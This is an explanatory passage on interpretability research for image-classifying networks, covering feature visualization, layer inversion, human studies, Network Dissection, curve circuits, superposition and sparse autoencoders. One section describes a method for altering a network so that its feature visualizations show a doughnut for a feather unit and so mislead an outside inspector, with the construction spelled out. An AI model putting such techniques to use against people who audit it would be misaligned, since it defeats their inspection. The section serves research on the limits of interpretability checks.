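When the only limit is on the image's norm, gradient ascent tends to fill the image with fine, noisy patterns. (A later section discusses unrecognisable images that networks classify with high confidence.) Olah and colleagues offer a partial explanation: pooling and strides of more than one pixel produce checkerboard patterns in the gradient. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) offers another, based on the first layer, where the filters for the broadest edges had an average activation of 90 and those for the finest edges 5.4. Layer 2 may need larger weights on the fine filters to use both kinds, and backpropagation then multiplies the gradient by those larger weights as it passes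 back to the pixels.

Working with a near-copy of AlexNet, Yosinski and colleagues applied up to four corrections between the steps of the climb.

| Correction | Problem it addresses | What it adds to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink all values slightly | A few extreme pixels dominate | Moderate contrast |
| Blur the image | Fine noise | Smooth areas |
| Set the faintest pixels to zero | Weak patterns fill the background | A plain background |
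| Set the pixels that matter least to zero | Weak patterns fill the background | A plain background, sometimes only outlines |

For the last correction, they estimated how much a pixel matters by multiplying its colour values by their slopes and adding up the results.

They tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked four by looking at the pictures. Their favourite relied mainly on blur and used no clipping. They write that a person could guess the category from a set of these pictures in nearly every case. This is partly because of how they chose the settings, so it is weak evidence of how well the pictures represent the network. But blurring adds no information about gorillas, so the gorilla features in the pictures must have come from the trained weights. Some pictures of beetles also had a coherent structure more than 100 pixels across, which smoothing neighbouring pixels would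 not produce.

The nine photographs that most activated one unit in layer 5 all showed dogs' faces, but the images generated for that unit contained hints of flowers. The unit did respond to flowers on a blanket in another picture.

### Dumbbells with arms

In June 2015, three Google employees, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, published similar pictures in *Inceptionism*, a post on the company's research blog. They required the images to have statistics like those of photographs, such as a correlation between neighbouring pixels. Their images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with a weightlifter's arm attached, and they suggested that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm.

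The constraint makes the images smooth but doesn't add arms, so the arms in the dumbbell images reflect what the network learned. The images don't show how much the network relies on arms when it labels something a dumbbell. Testing that would require photographs of dumbbells without arms, such as dumbbells lying on the floor, and Mordvintsev and colleagues report no such test.

They also started from ordinary photographs and amplified a whole layer at once. Olah and colleagues describe this as maximising the square of the layer's activations. The slope of a² is 2a, so an activation of 4 gets twice the push of an activation of 2, and whatever is already strong grows fastest. A cloud that slightly resembles a bird becomes a detailed bird. Much of the result therefore depends on the photograph, with horizons filling with towers and leaves with birds and insects. The pictures show roughly how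 complex a layer's patterns are, but not what any single unit responds to.

### A learned image generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) replaced the hand-written constraints with a learned one in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. Two of them had trained a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into an image. It learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations in layer 6 of Caffe's version of AlexNet, and to make the results hard to tell from real photographs. To visualise a unit, the program changes the generator's input numbers instead of the pixels, so it can only produce images the generator can draw.

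The pictures look almost real, so Nguyen and colleagues tested how much of them comes from the generator. They trained three new networks on 2,000 categories each, 1,000 with normal photographs and 1,000 with altered ones. For the first network they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled them, for the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. The same generator produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details for the altered categories, so these properties depend on the network under study.

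The test covers layout, colour and sharpness, but not which objects appear together. A photograph of a lawn mower on grass cannot show whether a unit responds to the grass, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in a generated image is better evidence that it does. That argument is weaker for their own method, because the generator may have learned to add grass if most mowers in the training photographs stand on it.

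The method also worked best on the network that the generator had learned to invert. The images were worse for GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network from the 2014 contest, and worse still for a 50-layer network. A less clear image may therefore mean only that the generator suits the network less well.

### Small movements and a different set of coordinates

Olah and colleagues used weaker constraints on GoogLeNet. Before each step, their program randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, changed its size by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. Suppose a filter with weights 1, −1, 1, −1 moves four pixels at a time. Stripes with values 9, 0, 9, 0 give 18, but after a shift of one pixel they give −18, so drawing them does not raise the filter's average output. The constraint favours patterns that have a similar effect after small movements, as most objects in photographs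 do.

They also had the program describe the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and adjust the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. Photographs vary more in their broad waves than in their fine ones, and the program scales its steps to match. It treats colours similarly, because red, green and blue usually rise and fall together. These changes do not affect which image has the highest activation, but they change the path the program takes towards higher activation. That path determines which local peak the program approaches, and they stopped it while the activation was still rising. The finished picture therefore also reflects the statistics of photographs.

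A single generated image can give too narrow an idea of what a unit responds to. For one unit, the basic method produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds to fur. The photographs that activated the unit supported this, and they included one of a spoon with a fur-like texture. Rewarding differences can also mislead, because it sometimes adds details, such as eyes, that make the images differ but are unrelated to the unit.

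### Reconstructing a photograph from one layer

The same kind of search can show what a whole layer retains. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, recorded all of a layer's activations for a photograph, then started from noise and looked for an image that produces the same activations. With Φ(x) for the activations of image x and Φ₀ for the recorded ones, the program minimises

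‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + penalties on x

One penalty limits extreme values. The other, total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A jump from 0 to 10 adds 100, but two steps of 5 add only 50 in total, so the penalty favours gradual changes and softens edges. Unlike the deconvnet, the method uses no switches from earlier layers, so whatever it recovers comes from the chosen layer or from the penalties.

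Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 validation photographs from their activations in Caffe's version of AlexNet. The errors below compare the activations of each reconstruction with those of the original photograph, not their pixels, and 100% is the average distance between the activations of two different photographs.

| Layer | Error | Appearance of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | Almost the original photograph |
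| 3 | 14.4% | Faithful but less sharp |
| 5 | 25.7% | Faithful but fuzzy |
| 7 | 17.1% | Similar parts in a different arrangement |
| 8 | 8.5% | Some parts still identifiable |

The convolutional layers thus keep most of what is visible in a photograph. Layers 7 and 8 lose the position and number of objects. From a photograph of a flamingo, the program produced several flamingos or parts of them, in different places and sizes. The network responds to these images in nearly the same way as to the original.

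Layer 8 has only 1,000 numbers, and many different images can match them, so the low error there does not mean that the picture is accurate. With a weaker smoothing penalty, the error fell further, to 5.3%, but the image barely resembled a photograph. Much of the natural look of the reconstructions from the last layers therefore comes from the penalty.

A network's final probabilities retain more information about an image than its label. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from AlexNet-style activations. It recovered colours and rough outlines from the predicted probabilities alone, though some of this detail may come from what the second network learned about photographs in general. As with frozen features, later layers may not use everything that can be recovered from a layer's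 activations.

### Testing the pictures on people

Until 2020, researchers had mostly judged generated images by how they looked. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured whether the images help people predict what a unit responds to. Participants saw reference images for one GoogLeNet unit, either generated with the method of Olah and colleagues or taken from ImageNet. They then chose which of two new photographs strongly activates the unit, a task where guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

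| Reference images | Generated | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating, 10 participants | 82% | 92% |
| The same, 23 participants | 72% | 91% |
| One strongly activating, 23 participants | 64% | 73% |

Participants were close to chance without references, so the generated images helped. Photographs helped more, and participants answered almost four seconds faster with them. Experts did no better than lay people. Units that researchers had picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones, which eases the worry that published examples are unrepresentative.

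One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, because the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how a network handles natural images, so this is the right test. This is reasonable, but the test does not measure the main advantage that supporters claim for generated images, which is that they separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely appears alongside it. Someone who has seen nine photographs of mowers on grass can pick the tenth without knowing whether the unit responds to the mower or the grass. A test with mowers on concrete could give a different result.

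In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same task to test whether newer networks are easier to interpret. They tested 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 online participants and 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about a million.

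When Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder. People did worse with generated images than with photographs for every network on which the team tried both. The team did not generate images for vision transformers, because there was no generally accepted method for doing so. The comparison of generated images, unlike the one with photographs, may favour GoogLeNet, because researchers had developed the method mostly on that network. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the method's main settings for each network, but not every design choice.

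They then made the task harder for two of the networks by choosing the new photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the references were generated images, and dropped sharply when they were photographs. The harder task seems fair, because activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of images at the top to suggest that a unit responds to one thing at its peak and another just below. The high scores on the easy task therefore overstate how well people understood the units.

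A different way of dividing the network might still give better results. The experiment assumes that each unit represents its own feature, and Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that a network could spread features over many units.

### Networks built to give false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a generated image can be completely wrong about a unit. They took GoogLeNet's output unit for feathers and built a replacement that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a doughnut. The replacement relies on a small classifier that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for generated images, including the noise from which they start. Two intermediate units use this output to block either the feather signal or the doughnut signal. One way to write them, with a large constant of 100, is:

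- doughnut path = ReLU(doughnut − 100 × classifier)
- feather path = ReLU(feather − 100 × (1 − classifier))

| Input | Feather | Doughnut | Classifier | Feather path | Doughnut path | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Image during gradient ascent | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The replacement outputs the sum. As the program adjusts the image to raise that output, only the doughnut path has a slope, so the program draws a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer, and first-guess accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a 50-layer network, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same picture without any loss of accuracy. Instead of a classifier, that version uses added units that stay inactive for every photograph and switch on only at the much higher activations that generated images reach.

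Someone has to alter a network on purpose to get these results, and Geirhos and colleagues say that this may rarely be a realistic threat. The threat matters most if an outside inspector relies on the generated images to check a company's network. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an unaltered GoogLeNet. For each category, they compared the activations from a generated image with those from photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The generated images scored near 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only after that.

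Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. Their result supports the narrower claim that the early and middle layers process generated images largely differently from natural ones, even when the generated images reach a high category score. A picture could still show a feature that matters for photographs, such as a dog's fur, while the rest of the image is unlike any photograph. They also tested only one method, and only on the output units. They still call the pictures useful, and recommend them for suggesting hypotheses rather than confirming them.

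Their last argument is mathematical. Activation maximisation finds the peak of a function, which reveals little about the function's other values. For x between 0 and 1, the functions x and x²⁰ both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.9 the first is 0.9 and the second is about 0.12. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks in general, someone who knows only the images with the highest and lowest activations, and those two activations, cannot guarantee a better prediction for a new image than the midpoint between them.

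The proof concerns the worst case, and real units may be more predictable. People in the 2020 experiment did predict activations from generated images, at least for photographs that produced extreme activations. But the near-chance results at the 99th percentile in 2023 would be expected if the images reveal little about a unit's behavior below its peak activation. The three critical studies share several researchers, including Zimmermann and Brendel, so they are not fully independent.

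## What single units respond to and how they are connected

A generated image shows something that strongly activates a unit, but the unit may respond mostly to other things in ordinary photographs. Researchers therefore tested units on large collections of real images to find out whether each unit represents something a person can name, such as dogs or wheels. Some units do, but others respond to several unrelated things. Researchers also studied the weights that connect units, and later searched for components that are easier to understand than single units.

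### Detectors for a single category

Girshick and colleagues ranked about 10 million image regions by how strongly they activated each unit in layer 5 of R-CNN's fine-tuned copy of AlexNet. After removing regions that overlapped heavily, they displayed the 16 highest for each unit. The top regions for one unit showed people, and those for others showed text, red blobs or shiny reflections. One unit responded both to dogs' faces and to grids of dots. They concluded that a few units in layer 5 are tuned to a category, while the others jointly represent shape, texture, colour and material.

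The regions that most activate a unit can make it look more selective than it is. Suppose a collection contains 100 cats, and 18 of the unit's top 20 regions show cats. Lowering the activation threshold enough to include 80 of the cats might let in 400 regions in total. Precision, the share of included regions that show cats, would then fall from 90% to 20%.

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) counted a unit as a detector for a category, such as cats, only if it had both high precision (most of what activates it is cats) and high recall (most cats activate it). They tested the 256 units in layer 5 of Caffe's version of AlexNet on hand-labeled objects from PASCAL VOC 2007. Only a few of the 20 categories, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a unit that came close to meeting this standard. For most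 categories, even the best units lost precision quickly as recall rose.

They also measured how many units a linear classifier needs to recognise each category. They ranked the units by the size of their weights in a classifier that used all 256, then trained new classifiers on the top one, two, three, five, ten and so on. The table gives some of the results for the network before fine-tuning.

| Category | Units needed for 50% of full performance | Units needed for 90% |
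|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

The median category needed 40 units to reach 90% of full performance. Even for the "people" category, where one unit gave half of full performance, the classifier needed 14 more to get most of the rest. These numbers are upper limits, because a different way of choosing units might find smaller sets.

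In another test, Agrawal and colleagues replaced every positive activation with 1, recording which units were active but not how strongly. On PASCAL images, a classifier's mean average precision fell only from 74.1 to 73.7 with layer 7 activations and from 65.6 to 60.8 with layer 5 activations. Most of the information a classifier needs is therefore in the combination of active units.

### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

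Over a hundred of ImageNet's training categories are breeds of dog, so a dog detector in a network trained on them is not very surprising. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network with AlexNet's design trained only to name scenes. Its 2.4 million training photographs were labelled with scenes such as "bedroom" and "art gallery", but not with the objects in them.

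The researchers first tested which objects the network needed to recognize a scene. Starting with photographs in which people had outlined the objects, they removed one object at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least lowered the network's score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. Beds were among the last objects left in 87% of bedrooms, and windows in 21%. Bookcases were among the last in 96% of bookshops.

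"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" tested which part of a photograph activated a single unit by covering small patches at about 5,000 positions and recording how much the activation changed. In principle, a unit in layer 5 can respond to an area 195 pixels wide, but the area that affected its activation averaged only 72 pixels. Workers on Mechanical Turk looked at the 60 image regions that most activated each unit, named what they had in common, and marked those that did not fit. In every layer, around 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their regions.

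In layer 5, the researchers found 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, with each lamp unit responding to a different kind of lamp. Of the layer's 256 units, 115 did not detect objects. The number of units for an object correlated only moderately with how common the object was in a set of scene photographs (0.54), but strongly with how often it was the most useful object for identifying a scene (0.84). This suggests that the network learned object detectors because they helped with its task.

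The workers saw only the top regions, so their labels have the weakness that Agrawal and colleagues described. Zhou and colleagues also compared the units' responses with objects outlined in other photographs, and many units located their object well. This comparison is better evidence because it includes photographs that a unit should have responded to but did not.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this comparison into an automatic procedure. They combined several image collections in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, and added colour labels by program. The result, called Broden, covers 1,197 concepts. Most labels apply to particular pixels, but those for scenes and textures apply to whole images. For each unit, the procedure has five steps:

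1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's feature maps.
2. Set a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, measure the overlap between the marked pixels and those labelled with the concept, again as shared area divided by combined area. This ratio is the intersection over union.
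5. Give the unit the concept with the highest ratio, and count it as a detector if the ratio is above 0.04.

Suppose the images have a million pixels in total. The threshold marks about 5,000 of them, 3,000 show lamps, and 1,000 of the marked pixels show lamps. The union is 5,000 + 3,000 − 1,000 = 7,000 pixels, so the ratio of overlap to union is 1,000 / 7,000, or 0.14, and the unit counts as a lamp detector.

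The cut-off of 0.04 is low. In this example, a unit would pass with 310 shared pixels, even though only 6% of its marked pixels would show lamps. But marking the same number of pixels at random would give only about 15 shared pixels, a ratio of 0.002, so a unit that passes is clearly related to lamps, even if it also responds to much else.

The 0.5% threshold also puts common concepts at a disadvantage. If sky covered 200,000 of the million pixels, a unit that responded only to sky could score at most 5,000 / 200,000 = 0.025. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account by the same group, shows that looser thresholds favour common concepts. At the usual threshold, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at a loose one the best match for both was the colour brown.

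To check the labels, the researchers asked workers whether each label described the image patches that most activated its unit. They mixed in descriptions that people had written for the same units. The table gives the results for AlexNet trained on scenes. Its middle columns sort the units by their human descriptions.

| Layer | Units | Units with an accepted human description | Colours and textures | Objects | Automatic labels accepted for these units |
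|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 22 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 109 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 127 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 114 | 71% |

Units in the early layers respond mostly to colours and textures, and those in the last layer mostly to objects. In layer 5, workers accepted 91% of the human descriptions on a second check. The automatic labels were less accurate but still useful. In layer 1, the automatic labels often failed because Broden has few suitable words for simple patterns. Workers accepted no description for a quarter of the units in layer 5.

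The researchers usually summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, the count of different concepts that at least one unit detects. This count was higher for deeper networks than for AlexNet, and higher after training on scenes than on ImageNet. Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour large networks, since more units have more chances to match a concept. When they divided the count by the number of units, the 16-layer VGG network ranked first instead of the 152-layer network.

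The number of detectors can also change with little effect on accuracy. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, AlexNet's accuracy on scenes rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the network had far fewer detectors. When they removed the fully connected layers and tripled the number of units in layer 5, accuracy fell by half a percentage point and the number of detectors rose.

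Fine-tuning an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on scenes changed what many of its units detected, although 139 of the 256 units in layer 5 kept their concept. One unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. For most of the units that changed, the old and new concepts had some visual similarity, such as colour or texture.

### Single units compared with random mixtures

If units have a special role, they should match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of units do. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found no such difference in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They compared the images that most activated a single unit with the images that gave the highest randomly weighted sum of all the units in the layer. In both AlexNet and a network for handwritten digits, the images in each set had obvious similarities. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole layer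 rather than in single units.

Bau and colleagues tested the same idea by rotating layer 5 of AlexNet. A rotation replaces all 256 units with 256 mixtures, without losing any information. With two units it might look like this:

| Photograph | Dog unit | Lamp unit | Mixture 1: 0.8 × dog + 0.6 × lamp | Mixture 2: −0.6 × dog + 0.8 × lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 0 | 8 | −6 |
| Lamp | 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

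The next layer can undo the mixing, just as it can with the sum and difference of two activations. It can recover the dog unit's activation as 0.8 × mixture 1 − 0.6 × mixture 2, so the network can still give the same answers.

After a random rotation, layer 5 had 80% fewer unique detectors. Partial rotations produced smaller losses. In ten repetitions, the number also fell for AlexNet trained on ImageNet, though by less, probably because that network had fewer detectors to begin with. The researchers then retrained the layers above from new random weights. Accuracy on scenes was 51.9% with the original layer 5 and 51.7% with the rotated one, so the upper layers could learn to use the rotated units almost as well as the original ones.

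The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues judged a few top images by eye and accepted any similarity. In the table, the images that most activate mixture 1 would all show dogs, so a viewer wouldn't notice that it also responds to lamps. Bau and colleagues used many more images and a fixed list of concepts, which would reveal both responses. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found a real mixture whose top images looked like a consistent set of heads, but its overlap with labelled heads across the data was lower than that of the best single unit.

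The rotation experiment is stronger evidence because its measurement does not depend on the researchers' impressions. It shows that units match the concepts in Broden better than random mixtures of units do. Carefully chosen mixtures might match the concepts better still, so the experiment does not establish that units are the best components.

### Units that recur across networks

If a unit reflects something important about photographs, other networks might learn it too. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had found that AlexNet's first layer split into colour and greyscale filters in every training run. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li, Yosinski and colleagues looked for recurring units in all five convolutional layers. They trained four networks with AlexNet's design from different random weights, but removed the division between graphics cards to study only groupings that arise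 without it. Each network's top choice was correct for between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation images.

Each unit in one network was matched with the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations had the highest correlation with its own. Correlation does not depend on scale, so activations of 1, 2 and 5 on three images have a correlation of 1 with activations of 10, 20 and 50. A unit had no good match if its highest correlation was below 0.5.

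| Layer | Units without a good match in the other network |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

The two networks might still contain the same information, divided differently among their units. One could use six units for human faces, for example, and the other five. Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. An average of 4.7 units in layer 1 and 2.5 in layer 2 was enough for a fairly good prediction, so many units in the early layers correspond to a small group in another network. In layers 3 to 5, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different things or their method had failed to find the connection.

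Bau and colleagues also retrained AlexNet from different random weights, and the copies had similar numbers of concept detectors. This is compatible with the low match rates, because two networks could each have six lamp detectors that respond to different kinds of lamp, so that no pair has closely matching activations. A finding about the kinds of concept in a layer may therefore hold for other copies of AlexNet, but a finding about a particular unit in layer 4 probably will not.

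### Reading the weights of curve detectors

Knowing what a unit responds to does not explain how the network computes the response. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) compares a trained network to a computer program whose variables have lost their meaning. To reverse engineer the network, one must first understand the units and then the weights that connect them. The Circuits project, a series of articles by Chris Olah and others at OpenAI, tried to do this for InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet.

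The project began with three claims in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). As Dynamically Typed's *Distill* summarizes them, networks contain features people can understand, weights connect these features into circuits people can also understand, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that the third claim is true of many units in the early layers of AlexNet, but give it little support in the middle layers.

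Curve detectors are the project's most thoroughly studied example. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues describe a family of units in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves at a preferred angle. They drew artificial curves so that they could vary the angle and radius one at a time. They also sorted photographs by how strongly each activated a unit, and examined weaker activations as well as the strongest. The weak activations came from edges and corners, which resemble curves. The researchers concluded that the units have no second function, or at most a rare one.

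A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how weights can produce such a unit. Suppose the previous layer has units that detect straight lines, and we want a detector for the upper left quarter of a circle. That arc is vertical at its lower left end, diagonal in the middle and horizontal at its upper right end. The detector gets a weight of +1 for the matching line at each of these positions. It also gets −1 for a horizontal line at the lower left and a vertical line at the upper right, which belong to an arc that bends the other way. If each line unit that is on has an activation of 5, the sums are:

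| Pattern | Lower left | Middle | Upper right | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching arc | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Straight diagonal line | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Arc that bends the other way | −5 | 5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

The straight line activates the detector weakly because it matches part of the curve. No second function is needed to explain this response.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1's weights to work out its algorithm for detecting curves, then used the algorithm's main ideas to write the weights of a new network by hand. The new network's curve detectors responded to artificial curves much like the originals, across a range of angles and radii. This is a demanding test, because a vague or mistaken account of the algorithm would be unlikely to produce working weights. The account may still be incomplete, because the match was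 approximate and the original weights may contain details that matter for photographs but not for drawn curves.

Curve detectors are unsurprising in a vision network, and neuroscientists had already found similar cells in animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less expected family of units, which respond where a fine pattern meets a coarse or smooth one. Network Dissection could not identify these units correctly because its dataset, Broden, has no label for such boundaries.

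### Case studies and counts

Research on curve detectors and Network Dissection studied units in two different ways. In a case study, such as the one on curve detectors, researchers can run several tests on the same unit, check its weaker responses and explain how its weights produce them. This can show that a network contains a unit that works in a particular way, but not how common such units are, because researchers choose the ones that look promising and spend months on them.

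Counting the units that match a concept applies the same rule to every unit, so researchers can compare layers, networks and rotated versions of the same layer. But the total depends on the list of concepts and on the cut-off, and passing a low cut-off shows little about what else a unit responds to. The 114 object units in layer 5 of the scene network are therefore good evidence that objects matter more there than in layer 1, but the finding for each unit is less secure than the one about curves.

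As with classifiers on frozen features, neither approach shows by itself how much the network's final label depends on what a unit detects.

### Units with several meanings

Many units, which researchers call polysemantic, do not fit either approach well because they respond to unrelated things. An early example is the AlexNet unit that responds to dogs' faces and grids of dots, and *Zoom In* describes units in InceptionV1 that respond to both cars and dogs. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found such units in the two hidden fully connected layers of an ImageNet network. The image generated for one unit was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, and the same hybrid often appeared regardless of the starting image.

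One explanation is superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes this as a network encoding more features than it has independent directions, which forces some features to share units. An invented example shows how four units could represent six features if each feature turns on a different pair of units:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
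| Cars | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Windows | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Text | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Curves | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 responds to cars, dogs and windows, so no single label describes it. But the next layer can detect cars by computing ReLU(unit 1 + unit 2 − 1), which is 1 for a car and 0 for any other single feature. The scheme fails when a photograph contains both cars and curves, because all four units are then on and all six features seem to be present. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

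This is compatible with the rotation experiment. A random mixture of the four units would usually be harder to name than unit 1, but the particular mixture of units 1 and 2 is easier to name. The problem is finding the right mixtures without knowing the features in advance.

### Branches and the two graphics cards

The way designers arrange a network's connections can affect which units are grouped together. Each block of InceptionV1 has several parallel branches with filters of different sizes. In *Branch Specialization* (2021), another Circuits article, Voss and colleagues found that related units are grouped in the same branch. Dynamically Typed's *Three times Distill* gives the example of curve units, which are all in one branch with 5 × 5 filters.

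Voss and colleagues also revisited the split between AlexNet's two graphics cards, where most of the colour filters end up on one card. AlexNet and InceptionV1 both limit the connections between groups of units. A curve detector in a later layer can connect more easily to line detectors in its own group, so training may favour keeping them together. This would support the explanation that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton gave for the colour split. But InceptionV1's branches also differ in filter size, and a larger filter may suit curves better, so the curve units don't isolate the effect of limited connections.

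### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers now look for the right mixtures with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few components. If x is the list of activations at one position in an image, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Here b is a constant, each d_i is a direction, meaning a particular mixture of units, and f_i(x) is how active that component is. The autoencoder computes f_i(x) as a weighted sum of the activations followed by a ReLU. Its number of components is usually several times the number of units. The training loss, as given in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), is

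‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

where x̂ is the approximation. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards using few components.

In the example with six features, a car produces the activations (1, 1, 0, 0). An autoencoder with one component per unit needs two components to reproduce them, each with a strength of 1, so the second term is 2λ. A single component with the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) reproduces them with a strength of 1.41, so the second term is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a single component for cars, even though the autoencoder is given no labels for them.

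Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied autoencoders to five early layers of the Circuits project's network. The Circuits researchers had said in their original article that the curve units together cover all angles, but Gorton found gaps between the units' preferred angles. Some of the autoencoder's components responded to curves at the missing angles. Another component responded to gradual changes in brightness. The unit that contributed most to that component was one the Circuits researchers could not classify, and it responded to several different things.

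One unit responded to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split it mainly into three components, one for each curve and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. In these, the component that responded to both curves became weaker and the other two became stronger. This supports the suspicion, but also means the components depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents these results as examples and did not measure how often the method improves on single units.

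In an appendix, Gorton also tested whether components stay within one branch. The components for curves were among the most concentrated in the branch with 5 × 5 filters, but even the most concentrated component had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Many others were spread over several branches. The curve components therefore specialise only partly, and studying one branch at a time can miss part of a feature. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) followed up this work and reported examples of features spread across layers too.

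*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied the method to another image network, an 18-layer convolutional network, using autoencoders with 16,384 components, of which only 16 could be active at a time. It measured how clear a component's meaning is by taking the images that activate it most and computing the share that belong to their most common category. This share rose when the loss gave more weight to activations that already had a single meaning. The measure suits components for whole objects, but a perfect curve detector would score poorly because curves occur in many categories.

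Researchers still have to interpret the components that autoencoders find. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* notes that most still explain a component by displaying the images that activate it most. This works when the component responds to something in one place, but it can fail for components of vision transformers, whose response may depend on distant parts of the image.

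*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) questions whether single directions are the right components. The angle of a curve varies continuously, but both the original units and an autoencoder's components represent it with separate detectors for different angles. The paper instead uses blocks, which are small groups of directions that switch on together. In the simplest case, a block with two directions could represent a curve at angle θ by the pair (cos θ, sin θ). The block is on whenever there is a curve, and the pair of values gives its angle.

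When the researchers applied this to InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for curves at every angle and reconstructed the whole range. They also found patterns that correspond to (cos 2θ, sin 2θ). These values are the same for θ and θ + 180°, which explains why some units in the Circuits articles respond equally to a curve and the same curve rotated by 180°.

On this account, the curve detectors are real and the earlier measurements are still valid, but each detector shows only part of one larger component. The researchers chose curves because they could check their result against what the Circuits project had already established about these units. It is less clear how to check a block when nobody knows in advance what the network represents.

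## Images made to fool or mislead the networks

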